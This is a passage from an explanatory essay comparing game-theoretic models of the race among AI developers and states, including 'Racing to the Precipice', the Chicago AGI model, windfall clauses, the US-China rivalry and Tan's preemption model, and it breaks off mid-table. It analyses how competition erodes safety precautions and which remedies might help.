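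α is hard to estimate for AI. It is low if customers are slow to switch to a better model, but recursive self-improvement could make a small lead much more valuable.

The formula also implies that safety research may not reduce the risk developers run, because it doesn't contain the slope of *F*, which is how quickly the risk rises with *x*. If researchers found a way to halve the risk at every level, the developers would go twice as far, giving their customers more powerful AI at the same risk as before, unless they reached the technology's maximum first. The same is true for any shape of *F*, not just a straight line, if safety work puts every possible danger threshold twice as far away.

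### Why two rivals are the worst case

A lone developer has already won the contest, so it gains nothing from looser limits and takes no risk. Adding a second developer creates an incentive to take risks, but adding a third slightly weakens it, because a small advantage matters most against a single rival. With α = 3, loosening its limits by 1% improves a developer's chance of winning by 0.75 percentage points against one rival, 0.48 points against four and 0.27 points against nine. Polborn points out that the catastrophe is just as bad for the developer that causes it, however many rivals there are.

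A factory that shares a lake with many other users usually has little reason to be careful, because most of the damage from its waste falls on them. In the developers' game, adding rivals also weakens the incentive to be careful, because each developer expects a smaller part of the prize and so has less to lose from a catastrophe. But this effect is small as long as winning matters less to developers than avoiding the catastrophe.

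It would be a mistake for a regulator to apply this result literally, by blocking a merger that reduced three developers to two and approving one that reduced two to one. In other models, such as the one in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, splitting an industry among more firms raises the risk. Polborn's comparison also adds developers without changing how eager the most eager one is, whereas a larger field is more likely to include an extremely eager developer. If eight developers join the pair with α = 3 and one of them has π = 0.3, the lowest equilibrium risk is at least 7.3%, compared with 6.7% for the pair alone.

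### Getting stuck at a higher risk

The figures in the table are for the safest equilibrium, but there are others unless that one is already at the maximum level of recklessness. Maximal recklessness is always an equilibrium because, when every developer has loosened its limits as far as possible, one that tightens its own loses its chance of winning without reducing the risk. In the numerical example, every level between the safest equilibrium and the maximum is also an equilibrium.

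The model thus combines the two simple games. Two developers with α = 3 are in a prisoner's dilemma while the risk is below 6.7%, and in an assurance game above that. If they have somehow reached a risk of 20%, each would go back to 10% if the other did too, but neither will go first.

Polborn notes Hirshleifer's view that players of such games will naturally settle on the best equilibrium. In his island example, Hirshleifer expected two neighbours to build their dikes as high as the less willing one would build. Developers could also avoid the bad equilibria if they chose one after another, because the first could stop at the safest level, knowing that the rest would have no reason to go further.

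Laboratory experiments are less encouraging. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) collects results from several studies of a weakest-link game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. In Weber's version, each player gets 90 cents if they all pick 7, and 30 cents if they all pick 1. A player who picks 7 when another picks 1 loses 30 cents. By the fifth round, both players were choosing 7 in 86% of pairs. All players were choosing 7 in only 18% of groups of three, and in none of the larger groups. In all fourteen groups with eight or more players, at least one person was choosing 1.

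More rivals lower the risk at the safest equilibrium but make that equilibrium harder to reach. Ten developers with α = 3 could get the risk down to 3.4%, but if developers behave like the people in these experiments, ten will end up at the maximum, while two will probably get the risk down to 6.7%. The comparison is only rough, because developers can talk to each other and publish their safety policies, and they have far more than 90 cents at stake. But Weber notes that large groups find coordination difficult even when they can communicate.

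Experiments have found two ways to help groups avoid the lowest choice. Weber started with pairs and gradually added players until each group had twelve. When newcomers could see the results of earlier rounds, several groups stayed above 1, the lowest choice. Groups that started with twelve players all fell to 1, as did those whose newcomers had not seen the earlier results. Riedl and colleagues let players in groups of up to 24 choose whom to play with. Careful players excluded careless ones, who then became more careful to get back in, and soon everyone was choosing 7, the highest choice.

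Growing slowly might suit an industry that starts with a few developers who already trust each other. Exclusion is harder to apply to AI. In the experiment, a player who excluded careless players was safe from their mistakes, but a developer that excludes a careless rival can still be harmed by a catastrophe the rival causes. It could only try to make carelessness expensive, for example by persuading suppliers and customers to avoid the careless company.

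### A growing prize and other changes to the model

The prize in this contest stays the same size however powerful the technology becomes. If all the developers double their *x*, each has the same chance of winning the same prize as before, but the danger is greater. The model therefore includes the desire to be ahead of others but not the growing rewards on Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder. As a result, a lone developer takes no risk in the model but may keep climbing the ladder.

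It isn't difficult to put the two together. Suppose that when a developer raises its own *x* by 1%, the prize also becomes β% more valuable to it if it wins. The left-hand side of the condition for restraint becomes

π × [α(*N* − 1)/*N*² + β/*N*] / (1 + π/*N*)

where π is now the value of the prize at the level the developers have reached. The part with α is the temptation to get ahead, and the part with β is the temptation of a bigger prize, which remains even when *N* is 1. Take α = 3 and β = 1, and let the prize be worth 0.1 where the developers stop. A lone developer then runs a risk of about 8%, and two rivals run about 11%. With a fixed prize the figures were 0% and 7%. Removing the rival used to remove all of the danger, and now it removes only about a quarter.

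Polborn also assumes that developers choose once, all at the same time, but real developers release new models every few months and watch each other closely. A developer that expects rivals to match its looser limits within weeks has less reason to loosen them first, provided that such a brief advantage would not be enough to win the prize. Proceeding in small steps does not by itself provide protection, because the condition for restraint already depends on the hazard of each further step.

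Looser limits cost nothing in the main version of the model. This assumption is reasonable for letting an AI work with less supervision, which may even save money, but not for training a much larger model. Polborn therefore considers a version in which *x* is an expensive investment. Developers that care much less about winning may then stay behind the leaders. If the costs are high enough, even a very decisive contest need not push everyone to the maximum. Among developers that value the prize about equally, the most eager one still determines the level.

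The most questionable assumption is that all the developers share one danger threshold. If A's technology is safe at some level, so is B's, so B can catch up with A without adding any risk. This makes sense for the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, which didn't depend on who built the bomb. It makes less sense if AI catastrophes come from mistakes that one company makes and another avoids. At the opposite extreme, each developer's risk is independent. If each developer's AI had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 9.8% with two developers and 40% with ten. Extra rivals would then increase the danger even if each was just as careful as before. But caution would no longer be pointless for a developer behind the leader, because its restraint would reduce the total risk. AI is probably somewhere in between, since the companies train their models in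 similar ways but make many of their own mistakes.

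## The prisoner's dilemma account: trading safety for speed

A developer that could avoid a catastrophe by being careful may still cause one because it is in a hurry. Testing a model takes weeks, and chips being used for safety research can't train the next model. On the prisoner's dilemma account, each developer gives up some testing and safety research to reach a prize sooner, and would do so even if it knew that its rivals were being careful.

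The account assumes only that care takes time or money and that arriving first is worth a lot. Many people in the industry seem to accept both assumptions. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports insiders' view that it may be impossible to reconcile the race with safety. The account doesn't require uncertainty about where the danger lies, since a company can know exactly which tests it is skipping. It doesn't require superintelligence either, because a rushed release of a weaker model can also do great harm.

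### Racing to the precipice

The best-known version is a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman developed at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and presented in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Later researchers usually cite the 2016 journal version.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses its level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference, because they never finish their AIs.

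The maximum μ describes how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains only one point on a ten-point scale. If μ is 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one if it takes no precautions and its rival takes them all.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

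In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/μ, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing. Lowering safety also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, so it lowers the team's expected payoff by *d*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses full safety.

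With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, a team does best by lowering its safety to about 0.82 if its rival takes full precautions, and to 0.33 if the rival takes none. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each team cuts corners whatever the other does, though here it chooses a level of safety rather than one of two options. Both teams settle at 0.5, which gives each a 25% chance of winning safely, compared with 50% if both took full precautions.

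### When the teams know how far ahead they are

If every team knows every capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

*s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*

To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the second team would have to set its own safety more than Δ lower, which would give it at most an *s* − Δ chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the second team. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e* without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake.

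For example, suppose the leader's capability is 0.8 and the second team's is 0.5. If enmity (*e*) is 1, the leader can raise its safety level only to 0.3 without giving the second team a reason to overtake, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6. The second team could still win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.3, but letting the leader win is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3, to the second team. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

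The average gap between the top two teams is μ/(*n* + 1). When μ is no larger than *e*, the average risk of disaster is therefore

1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)]

When μ is larger than *e*, some leads are long enough for full safety, and the formula gains an extra term, (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ]. The table gives the average risk for μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
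|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. Ignorance is also safest in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak. A leader that can see its rivals' capabilities takes large risks if one of them is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy would make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement.

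The finding about information also depends on the teams choosing only once. Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that a static race leaves out what developers can see each other do. In their model, two firms continually decide whether to stop. If each firm would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, both may keep going until a disaster occurs.

### The Chicago model

*Racing to the Precipice* assigns capability at random, but companies can buy it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago, with Mattias Polborn, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which makes it more likely to get there first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely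 but delays arrival.

Their main result is that when more firms split an industry's fixed resources, each firm devotes a larger fraction of its own resources to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

In the model, when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, AGI is an expected loss even for the firm that builds it, yet the firms keep racing. As an invented example, suppose the winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and every firm loses 300 if there is one. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, reaching AGI is worth 80 − 60 = 20 to the winner. At a 30% risk it is worth 70 − 90 = −20, so the firm would rather nobody built AGI. But if a rival builds it at the same risk, the firm gets −90. Because the firm is exposed to the catastrophe either way, it does better by racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the university's public policy school, that such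 firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

The prisoner's dilemma could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while spending billions of dollars building it. Bueno de Mesquita thinks firms, whether public-spirited or not, may support common rules because the rules would relieve the pressure to match their rivals.

In the model, giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms use part of the extra for safety, but more dangerous if the number is above it. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A government project that put safety first could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to slow down.

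### Whether more rivals make the race more dangerous

In Polborn's model of an unknown danger threshold, risk is highest with two rivals and falls as more join. A year later, he reached the opposite conclusion with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, so the difference must come from the models' assumptions.

An important assumption is whose carelessness can cause the catastrophe. Polborn notes that any developer can cause it in his earlier model, while only the winner of the contest can in *Racing to the Precipice*. In that model, a team's carelessness does no harm if it loses, and a team in a large field will probably lose.

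Changing that one assumption is enough to reverse Polborn's result. The first column of figures below comes from his numerical example, with a moderately decisive contest (α = 3) and a prize worth a tenth of what the catastrophe costs (π = 0.1). The second keeps the same contest and prize but lets only the winner's AI cause the catastrophe:

| Developers | Any developer can cause the catastrophe | Only the winner can cause it |
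|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 19.7% |

When the number of developers rises from two to ten, the advantage from being slightly more reckless falls by a factor of about three. If only the winner can cause the catastrophe, the danger to the reckless developer falls by a factor of five, because it wins one time in ten instead of one time in two. The danger falls more than the advantage, so recklessness becomes more attractive.

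When a new company enters, the Chicago model splits a fixed pool of resources among more firms, but the company may bring its own money and chips. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives every developer its own computing power and lets it choose how much to devote to capability research. The race runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any developer ruins them all, and finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of a prize.

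Gan first assumes that adding developers doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research effort, so each contributes a smaller part of it. Two developers then put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. Gan also tries assuming that every new developer adds as much hazard as each existing one. The incentive to race is then strongest with three developers and weakens beyond that, so each may slow down as the field grows. The total risk still rises in all of Gan's examples, which go up to five developers, because more developers could cause a catastrophe.

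These figures are illustrative and do not estimate the real risk, but they make it hard to treat two rivals as the worst case in general. Polborn's result also depends on all developers sharing one danger point, which is unlikely if they make different mistakes. *Racing to the Precipice* has its own exception, in which extra teams reduce the risk because a weak and therefore reckless team is less likely to win. It applies when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

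*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, especially if their systems are technically similar. But competition can also lead a firm to wait and let its rivals discover the problems, which is useful only if the rivals' mistakes are survivable.

### Leaders, laggards and near-term rewards

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams earn nothing until one of them wins. Actual AI developers sell their models during the race, and that income affects whether a company that has fallen behind will give up. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, includes both the reward for winning and the income from sales.

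The players in Stafford and Trager's model are states, though the incentives apply to companies too. A leader and a laggard build up knowledge over time, at a speed that depends partly on luck. Each advance brings an immediate benefit, but some turn out to harm both players when someone first deploys them. The first player to reach a major milestone, which Stafford and Trager call transformative AI, gets a large benefit, and the other suffers a loss. In each period, the leader can share some of its discoveries.

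When small advances pay little, the leader can persuade a laggard to drop out if it is far enough behind. Suppose that racing costs the laggard 10 a year and gives it a 5% chance of a prize worth 100, for an expected value of 5. If its near-term products earn 3, it loses 2 by racing and needs little persuasion to stop. If they earn 12, it gains 7 by racing even though it will almost certainly lose the prize, so the leader would have to offer at least 7. But removing a 5% threat to the prize is worth only 5 to the leader, unless it also fears the laggard's accidents.

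When both small advances and the final prize are valuable, a leader and a laggard can avoid a race only if the laggard is close enough to force the leader to make a deal. Sometimes the gap also can't be too small, presumably because a laggard that is nearly level won't give up its own chance at the prize. AI companies already earn billions of dollars from models that are far from the end of the race, which suggests that few of them will drop out just because they are behind.

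Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share some of its discoveries while the laggard stays out of the most dangerous research. Regular payments wouldn't work, because the leader would stop paying once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. A single large payment wouldn't work either, because the laggard could take the money and continue the dangerous research. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard strong enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise. The deal can hold even if neither side can fully check what the other is doing.

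Their precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. By their count, about 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons and only nine have done so. Military alliances also contributed to that record, and some critics worry that civilian help spread weapons technology. Sharing AI discoveries carries a further risk because it narrows the gap between leader and laggard, and in *Racing to the Precipice* a narrow gap makes the leader careless. If the deal collapsed, the race could restart from a worse position.

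### Sharing the prize

A different remedy is to keep every developer in the race but make losing less bad for them. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much this might help. In the model, three racing developers run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The risk would fall to 12% if speed no longer affected who got the prize, and to 6% under a common speed rule chosen for the developers' joint benefit. The contest for the prize therefore seems to cause nearly all of the risk above 6%.

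But the contest's share of the gap depends on the order of the changes. If each developer first had to take full account of the hazard it creates for the others, the risk would fall to 33% with the contest still in place, and the contest would explain only about two fifths of the gap. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the developers race as fast as they do in a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce such a race, and real developers may care less about the contest.

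One way to share the prize is a windfall clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Developers would promise in advance to give a large part of any extremely high AI profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to *Racing to the Precipice*. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. A second number, *w*, measures how much the developers dislike seeing the money go to those causes, from 0 if they value it as highly as their own profit to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. Developers then behave as if enmity had fallen from *e* to

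*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*)

In the earlier example, the leader was 0.3 ahead, enmity was 1, and the chance of disaster was 70%. Suppose *w* is 0.2, so the developers value the good causes nearly as much as their own profit. If the winner promises half the prize, effective enmity falls to 0.56, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.54. If the winner promises three quarters, the leader can take full precautions. The leader's expected payoff then rises from 0.3 to 0.85, because a certain quarter of the prize plus a donation it values is worth more than a 30% chance of the whole prize. The loser's payoff rises from 0 to 0.6.

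The remedy works only if the developers care about where the money goes. If *w* is 1, the formula leaves enmity unchanged, however much the winner gives away. The donation makes winning less valuable, but it doesn't make losing any better compared with a disaster. In this model, a tax that paid for something the developers didn't value would therefore not make them more careful.

Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise to share any extraordinary profits. Bova and colleagues find that developers gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead. The promise could be written to take effect only once every developer has signed, so that none could benefit without joining. Making the winner pay is harder, because a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The clause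 also would not cover ordinary profits, so it would not stop a developer that is behind from racing for near-term sales.

Gan considers a case in which every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer would bear the full hazard that its research added. They would then slow to the pace that a common rule would set, even without such a rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

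### Copying rivals and falling behind

All these models assume that developers calculate their best move. Evolutionary models by The Anh Han of Teesside University and colleagues instead assume that developers copy whichever strategies have done well. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the basic version. If skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, unsafe development spreads whenever the risk of disaster is below 78%. Developers as a group, though, would be better off with safe development at any risk above 33%. A disaster in this model harms only the developers who took the risk, so counting harm to outsiders would lower the 33% threshold. If the prize is very distant and everyday sales matter more, developers can be too cautious. Cimpeanu and colleagues find less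 unsafe development in networks where a few developers have many more connections than the rest, which suggests that regulators could concentrate on those few.

Human players also respond strongly to their rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which paid more and moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players did not choose safe development more often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

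The opponent's previous move was a better predictor. Among players who were level with their opponent and had played safe in the previous round, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons, and the players risked only their own winnings. The results support the idea that competition drives carelessness, but they don't prove that the players were in a prisoner's dilemma. Many matched their opponent's moves, as people do in an assurance game, though matching can also make sense in a prisoner's dilemma with many rounds.

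### Care, capability and the choice of remedy

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team's capability is random, and the team chooses only how careful to be. Some team always builds the AI, and there is no risk if the winner takes full precautions. On the threshold account, a developer chooses how capable to make its AI, and precautions may not be enough to make a given level safe. A developer without rivals would have no reason to skip precautions, but it might still climb to the next rung of Yudkowsky and Soares's ladder for the money.

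The accounts also disagree about where the hazard comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it comes from the level reached, as if disaster struck when the most advanced firm crossed an unknown threshold. A firm that reached the same level more slowly would run the same risk. Slower development helps only if developers learn something useful in the extra time. Gan assumes that they do, and that a year of safety research at the normal rate reduces the hazard at every later level by almost two thirds. If developers learned nothing from safety research, slower development in Gan's model would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

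The danger can depend on both how capable a system is and how soon developers build it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the level of capability that developers can handle safely rises over time, and the danger comes from exceeding it. A capability that would be reckless to develop this year might be safe in three years, if safety work keeps up.

If the danger comes from haste, policy can leave capability uncapped and make speed less rewarding, by dividing the prize or fining companies that skip tests. Rules that only require more safety work may reduce the risk less than hoped. In Gan's model, when every developer has to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the developers put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4%. If the danger comes from the capability level itself,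 policy has to make the next level less profitable or forbid it. Even a windfall clause that persuaded every developer to take full precautions would fail if no known precaution worked at that level.

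## The arms race account and its reversal when everyone shares the danger

The arms race account holds that AI gives its owner power over rivals, and that the United States and China keep racing because each is afraid of living under the other's AI. A state that loses the race might have to do whatever the winner says, while a company that loses can merge with the winner or sell something else.

### What a state could lose

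The fear depends on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology large enough "to achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) explains how AI might provide one. AI that could do most human work would speed up science and the economy, and a state far ahead in both could build weapons that nobody else could match. Nuclear weapons currently protect weaker states by letting them strike back, and a state that lost this ability might never recover. According to some of the analysts cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), AI might remove it by locating a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making an impenetrable missile defence possible.

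A small lead might be enough to win the race, because recursive self-improvement could turn a six-month head start into a lead of several generations of AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He feared, among other things, that a dictatorship would use superintelligence to make its rule permanent. Telling someone with this fear that the race is dangerous won't change their mind if they think losing would be as bad as an accident, and more likely.

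When one state acts to protect itself, it can make others less secure, so they arm too, and everyone may end up less safe than before. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. American officials may regard a lead in AI as protection against China, but Chinese officials have to consider what else the United States could do with it. If China speeds up its own AI development in response, the Americans have a new reason to worry. AI makes the dilemma worse because the same model can defend a computer network or attack one. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side can easily misjudge how far ahead the other is.

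In the American debate of September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower progress, and Republican leaders rejected a halt. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) thought both positions were meant to contain China. The article appeared in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper with its own reasons to publish that view, but it suggests that an American offer of restraint would not automatically reassure anyone in Beijing.

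### The argument in Washington

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first. In September 2026 President Trump refused to support a slowdown, citing China and saying "Whoever wins AI wins", according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). Qi reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, similarly said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Garekar writes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that Trump and his allies also consider the safety warnings overblown or self-serving.

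Amodei accepts much of the arms race account and still wants to slow down. Semafor reported that in January he argued that democracies must outpace autocracies without causing a catastrophe, and that he supported limits on chip exports to China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI might place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast "is reckless". He would therefore slow down only as much as the United States can without letting China catch up. Aschenbrenner similarly thought in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" some of it for extra safety work.

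If a lead lets a country be more cautious, the size of that lead matters. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and considers this a more important advantage than being a few months ahead in research. More computing power means more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so the United States could slow down and still expect to stay ahead. This depends partly on export controls, since China could narrow the gap if it could buy enough chips.

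Some critics doubt that a lead in AI would bring victory. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when a war also depends on factories, energy and allies. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* likens the company's beliefs about China to religious dogma.

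It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no obvious public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. The United States hasn't consistently behaved like a country in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, did announce a plan in 2025 to pursue superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But that is a company's plan, not a national programme, and American companies have announced similar plans. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may start to race because Americans keep saying that it already is.

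### How ruin drops out of the calculation

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that, for someone who fears both losing and catastrophe, no catastrophe is bad enough to outweigh the fear of losing.

In Tan's model, two players each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader and pays a cost *I*. The AI is worth *V*, which tends to grow over time. With probability π the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend. (In Polborn's model π was the value of the prize, but here it is a probability.) If the AI is aligned, the follower gets a share *S* of its value and the leader keeps the rest. If it is misaligned, both suffer a ruin that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

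Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A player wants to go first as soon as leading is worth more than following. To find that point, Tan sets the two payoffs equal. The ruin term, (1 − π)*D*, is on both sides, so it cancels. What remains is (1 − 2*S*)π*V* = *I*, and the race ends in deployment when the AI is worth

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

*D* isn't in the formula. With a cost of 100, a ruin of 1,000, a follower's share of 0.1 and an 80% chance of alignment, the players deploy when the AI is worth 156. The leader then expects 112.5 from its share of the prize but pays the cost of 100, while the follower expects 12.5 from its smaller share. Each also has a 20% chance of losing 1,000, so each expects to lose 187.5 overall. Both would have been better off if nobody had deployed. A lone developer, which would keep the whole prize, would wait until the AI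 was worth 375.

If ruin were ten times worse, the lone developer would wait until the AI was worth 2,625. The two rivals would still deploy at 156, and each would now expect to lose almost 2,000. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of AI values at which a player deploys despite an expected loss. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the AI must be worth more to justify deployment, but the rivals still deploy at the same value.

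Deploying early also gives up the safety research the players could have done in the meantime. Tan assumes the chance of misalignment shrinks by the same proportion with each year of research. If eight years of work brought the chance of alignment to 80%, another eight would bring it to 96%.

The players so far have been equally good at safety. If each instead believes it is the more careful one (at least one must be wrong), fear of catastrophe speeds up the race. Suppose the winner takes everything, so that *S* is zero and the players would normally deploy at 125. A player that thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's has only a 75% chance will deploy at 62.5. If it puts the rival's chance at 70%, it will deploy an AI that is worth nothing, just to keep the rival from going first. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and notes that the heads of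 several AI companies have justified building AI by saying they would do it more safely than others.

### What changes if both can wait

Ruin cancels out because Tan compares deploying first with deploying second. A follower is by definition a player whose rival has deployed, so the dangerous AI exists in both cases. The model has no payoff for the case in which nobody deploys.

Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows how much this matters. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so waiting is worth roughly zero. Leading must then be worth more than zero, so the threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, which rises with *D*. With the same numbers as before, the threshold is 375, the same as for a lone developer.

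It isn't hard to add the missing case to the AI race. Let *q* be the chance that the rival deploys if this player holds back. Otherwise nobody deploys and both get 0. Holding back is then worth *q* times the follower's payoff, and a player deploys only if *V* is above

[*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*] / [π(1 − *S* − *qS*)]

With the other numbers unchanged, this gives the following thresholds:

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Ruin costs 1,000 | Ruin costs 10,000 |
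|---|---|---|
| 100% | 156 | 156 |
| 90% | 185 | 463 |
| 50% | 294 | 1,618 |
| 0% | 417 | 2,917 |

The cancellation is exact only in the top row. If there is even a 10% chance that the rival will wait, a worse catastrophe makes a player more cautious. (The bottom row is higher than the lone developer's 375 because a leader still gives a tenth of the prize to the follower.)

The rival is making the same calculation, so if ruin means a loss of 1,000, the players are back in an assurance game whenever the AI is worth between 156 and 417. That range is exactly Tan's suicide region. Within it, there is one equilibrium where both players deploy and another where both wait.

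In 2025, Lisa Abraham and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment outweighs the benefit of going first. Tan responds that their model describes the choice before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, a player has to assume that its rival is accelerating. That may be true of some races, but it is an assumption, and the results of Tan's model depend mostly on it. Tan's prediction that a smaller AI disaster would not slow the race also depends on it. If such a disaster convinced both sides that ruin would mean a loss of 10,000 rather than 1,000, players who thought their rival was 90% likely to deploy would raise their threshold from 185 to 463.

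### When pausing is the selfish choice

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let states pause, and find that a selfish state sometimes will. In their model, two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. Four variables determine the result:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
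- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, measures how bad a catastrophe is for each state. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −*C*.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how unsure the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. In the formulas it works as the opposite of decisiveness: when σ is small, a slight edge nearly settles who wins.

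A state that pauses builds its AI with no risk of catastrophe. A state that races gets a head start, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. Suppose that the states are level, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. A racer then beats a pausing rival 82% of the time. The formulas give each state these expected payoffs:

| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race |
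|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
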